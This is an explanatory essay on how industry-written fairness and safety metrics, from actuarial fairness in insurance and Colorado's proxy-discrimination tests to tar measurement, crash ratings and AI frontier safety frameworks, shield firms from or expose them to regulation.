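European law first adopted the insurers' test and then dropped it. In 2003 the European Commission proposed banning sex-based insurance prices as part of a directive on equal treatment in goods and services. The member states had to approve the directive unanimously, and they added an exception. Directive 2004/113/EC banned sex-based differences in individual premiums and benefits for new contracts, but let governments permit "proportionate" differences if sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and the insurer had "relevant and accurate" data. Governments that used the exception had to have the data published and kept up to date, so outsiders could examine the basis for the prices.

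All the member states used the exception for life insurance and annuities, and almost all used it for other products such as car insurance, according to Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018). Oxera is an economics consultancy that had earlier studied the subject for British insurers.

Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged a Belgian law that applied the exception to life insurance, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, argued that life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking and other habits. She said insurers used sex mainly because it was easy to record, and that this convenience could not justify unequal treatment.

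The court struck down the exception on March 1, 2011, on narrower grounds. Governments had argued through the EU Council that men and women might not be in comparable situations if their risks differed. The court answered that the directive's purpose was unisex premiums, so it treated the two sexes as comparable. An exception with no end date could prevent that purpose from ever being achieved, and was therefore incompatible with the EU's guarantees of equality. The judges did not dispute the statistics, and New Law Journal's *ECJ minds the insurance gap* (2011) explained that sex-based prices would be unlawful even with reliable data behind them.

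Insurers had until December 21, 2012 to comply, and the judgment could not be appealed, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011). EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, interpreted the ruling as covering contracts concluded after that date. Existing customers could keep their old terms, so insurers avoided the unfunded payments that had made the American Senate bill of 1983 easy to attack.

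### Prices, customers and substitute factors after the bans

Before the ruling, a study for the German insurers' association predicted that young women's car premiums would rise by 11%, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. The average increase in Montana had been more than four times as large, but the figures are hard to compare because the 11% is an industry forecast for several countries, while the Montana figure comes from a survey that also picked up general price increases and the end of marriage discounts. The effect on older drivers was likely to be small in Europe, as it had been in Montana. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) shows that the difference between the sexes occurred mainly among young drivers, and that men and women aged 40 had paid the same.

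The evidence is better on whether customers switched insurance. Germany's public health insurance never priced by sex, but its private insurance did until a ban took effect in December 2012. The ban made private cover relatively more attractive to women and less attractive to men. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) used a long-running survey of German households to compare how often women and men switched from public to private insurance before and after the ban. It found that women became more likely to switch relative to men.

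Adverse selection would predict this change, since women had paid more for private cover because insurers expected them to cost more. The design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison because it cancels out anything that affected both sexes equally. But the ban changed prices for both sexes, so there is no unaffected group, and the result does not show how much of the change came from women joining and how much from men staying away. A shift in who buys private insurance also does not amount to the spiral that insurers feared.

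Starting in January 2019, California banned insurers from using sex to set car insurance prices. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) predicted that women's premiums would fall. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz said he expected little change because sex had little effect on prices in the state. California's voters had decided in 1988 that driving record, mileage and experience should count most, which is roughly what the National Organization for Women had wanted in Pennsylvania.

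The effect was larger than Schwarcz expected, at least for the young. *Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) compared the price gap between young men and women with the gap between older men and women, and measured how the difference changed after the ban. The original gap of 15% shrank by 8 percentage points. This method removes price changes that affected all drivers and changes in the gap that were common to both age groups. It assumes that without the ban the gap would have changed equally in both groups. The gap could have narrowed because one sex paid less or because the other paid more, so the figure alone does not confirm the prediction about women.

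About half of the gap remained, which can happen without anybody breaking the law. Suppose that men cost an insurer $700 on average and women $500, that 70% of men but only 30% of women drive high-powered cars, and that engine power has no effect on claims once the driver's sex is known. With equal numbers of men and women, drivers of high-powered cars cost $640 on average and other drivers $560. An insurer that must ignore sex but can price by engine power will charge those amounts. Men then pay $616 on average and women $584, so $32 of the original $200 gap remains.

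The insurer need not intend this, because an ordinary pricing model will find the pattern in the claims data. Guidelines the European Commission issued after the Test-Achats ruling allow insurers to use factors correlated with sex, such as engine size, as long as they are risk factors in their own right. Engine power is not a risk factor in the example, but the insurer's figures would still show that high-powered cars cost $80 more to insure. Somebody would have to sort the claims by sex again to discover that the whole $80 comes from the mix of men and women.

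## Tests for unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms

Machine learning makes patterns like the one between engine power and sex harder to spot, because a pricing model can combine hundreds of variables without anybody choosing one that stands in for a protected trait. Insurers also use more outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, to set prices and to decide whether to insure someone and on what terms (underwriting). Since 2020, lawmakers, regulators and insurers have argued over what counts as proxy discrimination and how to test for it.

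### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Suppose a car insurer covers equal numbers of drivers from two racial groups. Drivers in group A cost it an average of $700 a year and drivers in group B $500, because the roads where group A drivers live are more dangerous. Renting a home, like engine power in the earlier example, has no effect on claims once a driver's group is known. But 70% of group A rent, compared with 30% of group B. The insurer has no data on race, so it charges renters their average cost of $640 and homeowners theirs of $560. Group A then pays $616 on average and group B $584. These prices satisfy actuarial fairness because renters cost the insurer $80 more on average than homeowners.

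The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2021) writes model laws for states to copy. It defined proxy discrimination as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a factor based on race", or on one of a few other traits, to deny someone insurance or a better rate. Under this definition, the insurer in the example passes unless somebody can prove that it chose home ownership in order to charge group A more.

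Senator Neil Breslin of New York and Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana sponsored this definition, and a committee approved it seven to three in March 2021. According to the minutes, NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting* (2021), Breslin argued that the word "proxy" implies deliberately choosing a substitute. Legislators who disliked a factor's effects could still ban it, as some had done with credit scores. The two main trade bodies for property and car insurers supported the definition. Representative Edmond Jordan of Louisiana, who voted against it, doubted that it would reduce discrimination at all.

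The definition would also apply to any regulatory material or guidance that a state's officials use, so a state that adopted it would limit what its own insurance department could mean by proxy discrimination. The commissioners' national association had already used that term without defining it. The list of traits omits sex, but NCOIL's chief executive told the committee that the definition would cover a deliberate substitute for gender.

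Other definitions do not require intent. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason. They point out that this can happen by accident when membership of the group predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know. Home ownership fails this test in the example because it predicts claims only through its correlation with race.

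Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate, proposed a rival definition at the NCOIL meeting on behalf of the Center for Economic Justice. It covers a permitted factor that causes "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes" because it correlates significantly with a protected trait. Home ownership would probably fall under this definition too, since the insurer could measure road danger directly.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (2021), known as SB 21-169, is harder to apply. It bars insurers from using outside data, or algorithms that use it, if the data correlate with a protected trait and the negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. An insurer could argue that group A pays only $32 more but costs $200 more, and a critic could answer that renting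 does not correlate with losses once race is taken into account.

*Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, distinguishes the competing terms without choosing between them. Unfair discrimination, in the traditional sense, means that prices do not follow costs. Disproportionate impact means that a protected group pays more on average. Intentional proxy discrimination is a form of disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating a protected group worse. Unintentional proxy discrimination depends on whether a factor loses predictive power when an analyst controls for the protected trait.

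| Definition | Proposed or used by | What decides the result | Home ownership in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional unfair discrimination | State rating laws, actuaries | Whether prices follow expected cost | Passes |
| Intentional proxy | NCOIL | Proof of purpose | Passes without such proof |
| Unintentional proxy | Prince and Schwarcz | Whether the factor is useful because it tracks the trait | Fails |
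| Unnecessary effect | Birnbaum | Whether the correlation causes an avoidable disparity | Probably fails |
| SB 21-169 | Colorado General Assembly | Whether the disparity exceeds a "reasonable correlation" | Disputed |

### How Colorado's draft test works

SB 21-169 required Colorado's insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers could show that they had tested their data and models. The commissioner's staff at the Colorado Division of Insurance started with life insurance. They began holding public meetings in February 2022, surveyed insurers, and released a draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, in September 2023. The draft covers only race and ethnicity, although the statute also protects traits such as religion, sex and disability.

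An insurer would first estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). This method combines the racial mix of people who share the applicant's name with the racial mix of the applicant's area. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two groups, and that 30% of people with the applicant's name are Black and 70% are white. If a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area, the odds that the applicant is Black are 30 × 6 to 70, or 180 to 70, which is a probability of 72%. The draft requires a yes-or-no label for each group but does not specify how to turn a probability such as 72% into one.

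The insurer would then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants, using one regression for approvals and another for the premium per $1,000 of cover. It would be allowed to control for the type and size of the policy, age, gender and tobacco use, so that the regressions estimate the gap between applicants who are alike in those respects. If the remaining gap is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large at least 5% of the time, the test would end. Small insurers would pass more easily because they have too few customers for a moderate gap to be significant.

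A significant gap leads to further testing only if it is large enough. The threshold is a difference of five percentage points for approvals and, for premiums, a group rate at least 5% above the average for all policies. If the premium threshold applied to the car insurer in the example, the insurer would pass, because group A's $616 is only 2.7% above the overall average of $600. If the draft compared the two groups directly, the insurer would have to continue testing, because $616 is 5.5% more than group B pays. The overall average includes the group being tested, which makes its disadvantage look smaller, especially if the group is large.

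Above the threshold, the insurer would look for the variables responsible. It would fit one model with all its underwriting variables and another that adds estimated race. If the coefficient on any outside data source differed between the two, that source would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to correct the problem.

This last stage could miss the proxies it is supposed to find, because both models predict the insurer's decisions rather than claims. In the example, home ownership fully determines the premium, so its coefficient is $80 with or without race in the model, and home ownership passes the test. If the models predicted claims, the coefficient would fall from $80 to zero once race was added. Real premiums are rarely simple sums, so the coefficients might shift slightly for reasons unrelated to race, and the draft makes no allowance for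 small differences. Colorado's statute refers to losses, but the draft test does not use them.

### Why the choice of controls matters

The result of a test can depend on which factors the insurer is permitted to control for, such as policy size. Suppose a life insurer charges $3 per $1,000 of cover on small policies and $2 on large ones, and 60% of its Black customers but only 20% of its white customers buy small policies. Black customers pay an average rate of $2.60 and white customers $2.20, a gap of 18%. If the insurer controls for policy size, the gap disappears and the test ends.

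Both results are correct, but they describe different comparisons. Controlling for size is reasonable if the higher price only covers paperwork, which costs more per dollar on a small policy. But it hides any harm from pricing by size. For example, it would have hidden how life insurers' higher rates for small policies affected women in the 1950s. The Colorado draft lets insurers choose which permitted controls to use. They would have to report their choice to the state, but the statute keeps such filings out of public records and private lawsuits.

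Age raises the same difficulty. Chibanda quotes a 2002 definition from the American Academy of Actuaries, under which a rating tool has a disproportionate impact if a protected class pays more or less on average, "controlling for other distributional differences". The accompanying example is a minority group that pays more for car insurance because its members are younger. The group suffers a disproportionate impact if age is the factor under examination, but may not if age is one of the controls.

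Controlling for race itself is instead a way to find out why a factor predicts claims. Chibanda describes a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study that did this for credit-based insurance scores. The scores predicted risk even within racial groups, and controlling for race, ethnicity and income weakened their effect without eliminating it. Credit scores therefore seem to be partly a proxy. The intent-based definition does not account for this, but Birnbaum's could cover it, since it applies to correlations that explain an outcome "in whole or in part".

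### The insurers' objections and the advocates' replies

*Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Klarkowski, 2025) contains the fullest statement of the insurers' case. It was written for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, whose members write 48% of American car insurance. Klarkowski argues that bias has no clear meaning in insurance, which is meant to treat people differently according to risk. On this view, an outcome is bad when "rate diverges from risk", whatever the customer's race. Removing a predictive factor because of its effect on a protected group would therefore probably make the remaining rates unfairly discriminatory, since they would no longer follow cost. That conclusion depends on how customers are grouped into risk classes, since a single price of $600 would also match the average cost of its class.

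Birnbaum told the NCOIL meeting that tests for disparate impact can make prices more accurate. He cited home insurers whose use of the age and value of houses in underwriting had excluded many communities of colour. He said that, after a legal challenge, the insurers found that these factors tracked race more closely than they tracked losses, and switched to the condition of the house, which predicted losses better and made cover easier to get. Nat Shapo, a former Illinois insurance regulator, replied that companies settle lawsuits for many reasons and that he knew of no record of insurers reaching such a conclusion. Birnbaum's example would be strong evidence if the insurers' data were public, but he gave the committee no figures.

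Klarkowski also says critics want everyone to pay the same price, but Birnbaum objected more narrowly to factors that predict race better than they predict losses. He accepted that some effects of past discrimination, such as the shorter life expectancy of Black Americans, cannot be separated from actuarial analysis. His remedy might not help group A, whose average premium would rise from $616 to $700 if the insurer replaced home ownership with a measure of road danger that explained the whole difference in cost.

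The objection to inferring race is partly sound. Klarkowski cites research showing that BIFSG tends to assign people to the majority group where they live, and notes that it cannot handle multiracial people or infer traits such as religion. These errors can make insurers look better or worse. If a fifth of the people in each labelled group belonged to the other, the $32 gap in the example would appear as about $19. Errors that depend on where people live could instead exaggerate a gap, for instance if the method correctly labels only the members of a minority who live in the most expensive areas.

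Klarkowski's argument against using race as a control is weaker. Klarkowski claims that adding any variable takes predictive power from the variables already in a model, so a factor might weaken for reasons unrelated to race. In an ordinary linear model, adding the result of a coin toss for each driver would leave the $80 effect of home ownership almost unchanged. Adding race removes it because race is related to both home ownership and claims. The objection is stronger for approvals, because Colorado's draft uses logistic regression for these, where coefficients can shift even when the new variable is unrelated to the old ones. Race may also stand in for something else, as it does for road danger in the example.

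Insurers say they do not collect data on race and do not want to, because of the privacy and legal risks. If they also reject estimates of race inferred from other data, nobody can measure racial gaps in their prices. The missing mileage data in Pennsylvania poses a similar problem.

State regulators are also divided over inferring race. For *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination* (2024), Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues surveyed officials in all 50 states and received ten responses. Most respondents thought actuarial soundness alone did not settle their concerns about unfair discrimination, but three opposed using BIFSG to infer race. One suggested that insurers ask customers to volunteer their race. The survey is a weak guide to regulators in general because it drew so few replies, many from officials already active on the subject.

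### What states require in 2026

Colorado has not adopted the quantitative test. The life insurers' trade body presented its own version of the rule in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023, applies instead. It requires insurers that use outside data to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them, assign responsibility to senior managers and answer for data from outside vendors. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), the state extended it to private car insurance and health plans from October 2025, but not to home insurance, which the statute also covers.

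Life insurers must report on their compliance every December, and car and health insurers every July. The regulation requires them to describe their tests for unfair discrimination, but the state has waived this until it adopts a testing rule. It reissued the waiver on June 10, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026). Five years after SB 21-169 became law, these insurers must document how they manage the risk of discrimination, but they do not have to meet any numerical threshold.

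In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers in Circular Letter No. 7 not to use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the result is not unfairly discriminatory. An insurer should look for disproportionate harm to protected groups, ask whether a legitimate reason explains it, and search for a less discriminatory alternative. Courts use a similar sequence in disparate impact cases, but there the plaintiff has to prove the harm and the alternative. The letter suggests several statistical measures but doesn't set a pass mark.

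Most other states that have acted rely on a model bulletin issued by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in December 2023. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems. It encourages testing for bias but doesn't prescribe a method. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

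The association has also developed a common set of questions for examiners inspecting insurers' AI systems, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Supplement. Insurers objected to early drafts (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Twelve states, including California and Colorado, began a pilot in March 2026. According to NAIC minutes from August, the pilot would run through September, and the association hoped to adopt a final version at its fall meeting in November. In August, California's insurance department was still asking insurers for basic information about how they used AI (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

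## When a metric written by industry protects it from regulation

Actuarial fairness has had very different effects in different disputes, though its definition hardly changed. It helped insurers defeat the unisex bill in Congress, but it did not help the employers in *Manhart* and *Norris*. It hindered insurers in 2021, when state regulators pressed the Casualty Actuarial Society to restore its principles on rates. Something other than the definition must explain these differences. Four questions drawn from the history of insurance help to sort such cases, though they are a working tool rather than an established legal or economic test.

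- Does meeting the metric end the legal inquiry? In Washington, a title insurance rate that soundly estimates cost is by law not unfairly discriminatory. Title VII gave employers no such defence.
- Does the metric omit the harm in dispute? Actuarial fairness compares prices with costs inside the insurer's own classes, so it cannot register an objection to the classes.
- Do the firms alone hold the data needed to test the metric or propose a rival? Only Pennsylvania's car insurers could have matched mileage to claims, and Equitable chose which factors went into its own experiment.
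- Can only its authors change the metric? The Casualty Actuarial Society's directors could withdraw their principles by a vote, but they could not delete the copy in Washington's statute.

### Capture and how to prove it

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Firms can't compel people to do things but a government can, so they ask it for subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. They often prefer barriers to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Producers can get this help even though consumers outnumber them, because each consumer loses only a little and a small group with a lot at stake finds it easier to organise (ProMarket, 2021).

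One of Stigler's examples is a technical limit, the weight a truck may carry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The damage a truck does to a road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves, so road protection doesn't explain the difference. Across all the states, Stigler found that limits were looser where railways had less to fear from trucks. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways' interests were only part of the explanation.

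Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as industry deliberately and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a researcher needs an account of the public interest that others can dispute, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused much of the shift. Few claims meet this standard. Perhaps the closest case, according to Carpenter and Moss, is the federal board that kept new airlines out of the main American routes for decades, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's role incomplete.

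The defeat of the unisex bill only partly meets the standard for capture. Barbara Lautzenheiser described in some detail what the insurers intended and did, and their actions almost certainly affected the result. But proving capture also requires showing that the bill would have served the public, which is hard because its effects would have varied a great deal between women and between types of insurance. A regulatory shield is a milder accusation and easier to establish. It requires evidence that meeting a metric stopped an inquiry into a harm the metric does not measure, whatever the firms intended and whether or not the public lost overall.

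Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. The distinction matters because Stigler's followers often concluded that captured rules should be abolished. A law that lets insurers define fairness may still stop them from charging loyal customers more, and repealing it would remove that protection.

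### Courts that accept firms' own practices

Firms can also shape the law without lobbying anyone. After 1964, American law forbade employers to discriminate but did not explain how to prevent discrimination. Many employers adopted antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Lawyers came to regard these as signs of compliance, and judges followed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what it requires. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such procedures.

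Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how this deference related to the outcomes of 989 cases. For each procedure that a judge accepted without asking whether it worked, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. For each procedure that a judge examined and found adequate, the odds were about 70% lower, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer almost as much as an examined one. An employee with the sample's average 43% chance of at least a partial victory would have only about a 20% chance if the judge deferred once.

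Krieger and colleagues could not rule out from written opinions that judges decided for the employer first and mentioned its grievance procedure afterwards. But the pattern also appeared when they compared cases decided by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise sided with employees more often. Even if judges only used the procedures to justify decisions they had already made, this would be a problem, because many of the procedures did little. Earlier research cited in the paper found that hiring goals with timetables, for which employers were held accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training mostly did not.

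In a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec picked out three conditions that encourage this kind of deference: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for firms. The insurance cases fit the first condition well. State rating laws prohibit "unfair" discrimination, a term vague enough that an official might ask actuaries what it means. Title VII, by contrast, protects "any individual" from sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court did not think it needed actuaries to interpret it. The second condition fits less well, because insurers had very clear measures of cost but no agreed measure of the harm their critics alleged.

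### AI policy and the argument from expertise

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports similar concerns in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for developers of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts said that agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, was an important way for the industry to affect policy. Wei and colleagues count a company's choice of safety and fairness metrics as one form of agenda-setting. One researcher complained that firms treated diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethics, although it was a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more of the statistics and can always produce others. The women's groups in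 Pennsylvania had faced much the same disadvantage.

Most of the people interviewed did not think American AI policy was already captured. The evidence since then is suggestive at best. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of 27 kinds of influence in 100 news articles, most often attempts to frame public debate or to avoid or reinterpret existing law. They say they did not measure the extent of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a list of attempts is evidence of action and often of intent, but not of a change in policy.

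There is also a good case for letting firms write the first version of a test. They know how their products work and where they fail, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology companies that supply this expertise have interests of their own, but people with no stake in an industry may know too little about it to write a useful test.

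Colorado's regulators held public meetings for a year and a half before releasing a draft rule on race and life insurance, yet the rule's last stage could still approve a pure proxy for race. Any actuary who worked with pricing models could have spotted this flaw.

Timing is another argument for private standards. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) warned that public rule-making was much slower than AI progress and that governments had little money to catch up. It proposed a market of private regulators. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, but the concern about speed does not depend on that. An early private standard can also give outsiders something to enforce, as the actuaries' principles did for consumer advocates. Without the principles, the advocates would have had to persuade regulators that prices should follow cost before arguing that a particular price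 did not.

Excluding the industry would not make a regulator neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and universities. Stigler's theory supports this, since it applies to any small, organised group with a lot to lose.

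These arguments are persuasive about who should draft a metric, but they don't justify exempting a firm that passes from further questions, or denying everyone else the data to check the result. The four questions are about those later decisions, and industry authorship doesn't count against a metric in any of them.

### Credit scoring

Fair, Isaac & Company installed the first commercial credit scorecards in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company. A clerk asked the applicant a few questions and added up the points listed for each answer on a printed card. The lender's managers decided what total was enough for a loan. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how Fair, Isaac's analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres, sampled handwritten files and compared borrowers who had repaid with those who had not.

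The files recorded only people the lender had chosen to lend to. Poon writes that early scorecards mechanically replicated those choices, while sorting borrowers more finely. If the lender had always turned away a group, its members had no repayment record, so the data could not show that refusing them had been a mistake. The scorecards measured the risk of default among people like the lender's existing customers and did not account for who had been able to become a customer.

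Congress banned discrimination in credit by sex and marital status in 1974, and added race, age and other traits in 1976. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) traces the dispute over credit scoring through these years. A national commission had endorsed scoring in 1972. When members of Congress worried about arbitrary refusals, the retailer Montgomery Ward defended the method, as did Bill Fair, a founder of the scoring firm Fair, Isaac. Ochigame recounts that the firm avoided the ban it feared.

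The protection was narrower than the one insurers enjoyed. Under Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules for the new law, lenders could use age as a predictor if their scoring system was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", but they could not count being 62 or older against an applicant. The Federal Reserve (2010) explains that no scoring system could consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, even if they predicted default. A system that left out age did not have to meet the statistical definition, according to the trade publication BankersOnline.

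The Federal Reserve also endorsed an effects test, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a sufficient business reason. A statistically sound scorecard could therefore still be illegal, but outsiders had little evidence to show that one was. Fair, Isaac kept its formulas secret, and Regulation B generally stopped lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so even lenders could not easily compare groups. Congress had to order a federal study of the subject in 2003.

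Outside pressure gave consumers access to their scores before it changed what the scores measured. Poon recounts that after California passed a law in 2000 and a federal rule seemed likely, the company set up a website where people could pay to see their own scores. This helped people check their standing, but no one can tell from a single score whether the formula treats two groups differently.

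### Machine-measured tar

The machine test for cigarettes protected tobacco companies much more broadly, even though a government agency ran it for 20 years. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission told manufacturers they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard method, and in 1967 it began testing brands in its own laboratory. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company had described this puff in the 1930s.

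The test measured what came out of a cigarette when a machine smoked it, and the commission said so at the time. Most smokers are addicted to nicotine, so, unlike the machine, they tend to take bigger or more frequent puffs from a weaker cigarette. A smoker who takes two 50-millilitre puffs a minute draws in almost three times as much smoke per minute as the machine. Manufacturers also put tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The holes stayed open in the machine, but a smoker's lips or fingers often covered them. A company could therefore lower its official figure without much reducing what its customers inhaled.

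The companies had strong reasons to expose each other's tricks, and they once did. In the early 1980s, rivals complained that the filter on Barclay, a brand advertised at one milligram of tar, worked better in the machine than in a smoker's mouth. The commission agreed that the figure was misleading. But competitors gained nothing from attacking the error that made all their light cigarettes look safer, so competition did not correct it.

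In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a $10.1 billion judgment against Philip Morris over the words "light" and "lowered tar", because it found that the Federal Trade Commission had authorised them. The metric had blocked a fraud claim about a harm the metric did not measure. The National Cancer Institute had already concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no evident benefit to public health.

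The commission withdrew its guidance in November 2008, more than 40 years after issuing it. The following month, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed smokers in Maine to sue over similar claims, and in 2009 Congress banned words such as "light" and "mild" unless the Food and Drug Administration approved them. The manufacturers had known more, and earlier, about how people smoked their products, but independent researchers could also gather evidence by measuring nicotine in smokers' bodies and counting deaths from lung cancer. Their evidence made it possible to discredit the test, though doing so took decades.

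### Crash tests that car insurers fund

Insurers have also written a metric that made another industry improve its products. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers founded in 1959 and still fund, has published crash ratings since 1995. Insurers pay for injuries and repairs, so they benefit if carmakers build safer vehicles. The institute buys most of the cars it tests from dealers, and other laboratories can do the same. The ratings have no legal force, so a car with the top rating must still meet federal safety standards, and its maker can face recalls and lawsuits.

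The first frontal test drove 40% of a car's width into a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Within about a decade most new models did well on it, but people were still dying in them. The institute studied real crashes and found that in about a quarter of the serious frontal ones, only the outer edge of the car had struck something, so the impact missed the main structure. In 2012 it introduced a test with a 25% overlap on the driver's side. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

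Carmakers then strengthened their vehicles, although some strengthened only the parts the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did as well. It began rating the passenger's side the next year. In 2022 it added a dummy in the back seat to the older frontal test, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs received the top rating.

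The frontal ratings compare a car only with others of similar weight, and they cover the danger to people inside it but not to people in a smaller car that it hits. The institute has studied that problem separately, but a shopper who buys a very heavy vehicle for its rating may make the road more dangerous for others. Within those limits, the institute kept making its test harder because its funders pay for the crashes that the test misses. Insurers had no comparable reason to look for faults in actuarial fairness, which measured their own prices.

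### How the cases compare

| Case | Passing ended the inquiry? | Harm omitted? | Firms alone held the data? | Only authors could change it? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unisex bill, 1983–84 | Largely, under state rating laws | Yes | Mostly | No | Protected insurers |
| *Manhart* and *Norris* | No | Yes | No | No | Employers lost |
| Mileage in Pennsylvania, 1986–88 | Largely | Yes | Yes | No | Protected insurers |
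| Equitable in Maryland | No final ruling | Yes | Mostly | No | Insurer kept its prices |
| Ratemaking principles, 2020–21 | No | No | Partly | Yes, except where statutes copied them | Restrained insurers |
| Credit scoring | Only for age | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly protected lenders |
| Cigarette tar | Often, until 2008 | Yes | No | No | Protected manufacturers |
| Crash ratings | No | Partly | No | Yes | Pushed carmakers to improve |

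The answers about legal inquiry and omitted harm match the outcomes fairly well, but partly by definition, because two positive answers describe a regulatory shield without explaining how it arose. Omitting a harm does little on its own to protect industry. Actuarial tables left out the objection to classifying people by sex both in *Manhart* and in the debate over the unisex bill, but the side relying on them lost in *Manhart* and won in the debate over the bill.

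Greater private control over changes to the metric seems to have accompanied more restraint on firms, the opposite of what one would expect. Private authors had the most control over the crash ratings and the ratemaking principles, which both restrained firms, while a public agency could have withdrawn the tar test at any time. The crash ratings differ from the others in who bears the loss if the metric is wrong, which none of the four questions covers. Control matters more to how long a restraint will last, as the withdrawal of the ratemaking principles showed.

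Access to data distinguishes Pennsylvania from the crash tests, but not the tar test from the crash tests, because outsiders had good evidence against the tar figures for years before there was any legal response. The questions also leave out political effort. The insurers' letter-writing campaign probably did as much to stop the unisex bill as anything in the definition of fairness, and a less organised industry with the same metric might have lost. Eight well-known disputes, several about the same industry, are also too few to show which answer matters most.

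## How AI developers' definitions of safety gain legal force

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks were voluntary, so a company that ignored its own risked little more than criticism. Legislators have since attached legal consequences to them, but not always the same ones. California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its framework. A bill that OpenAI backed in Illinois in April 2026 would have barred victims of a catastrophe from suing a developer that had followed a very similar document, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly.

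### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

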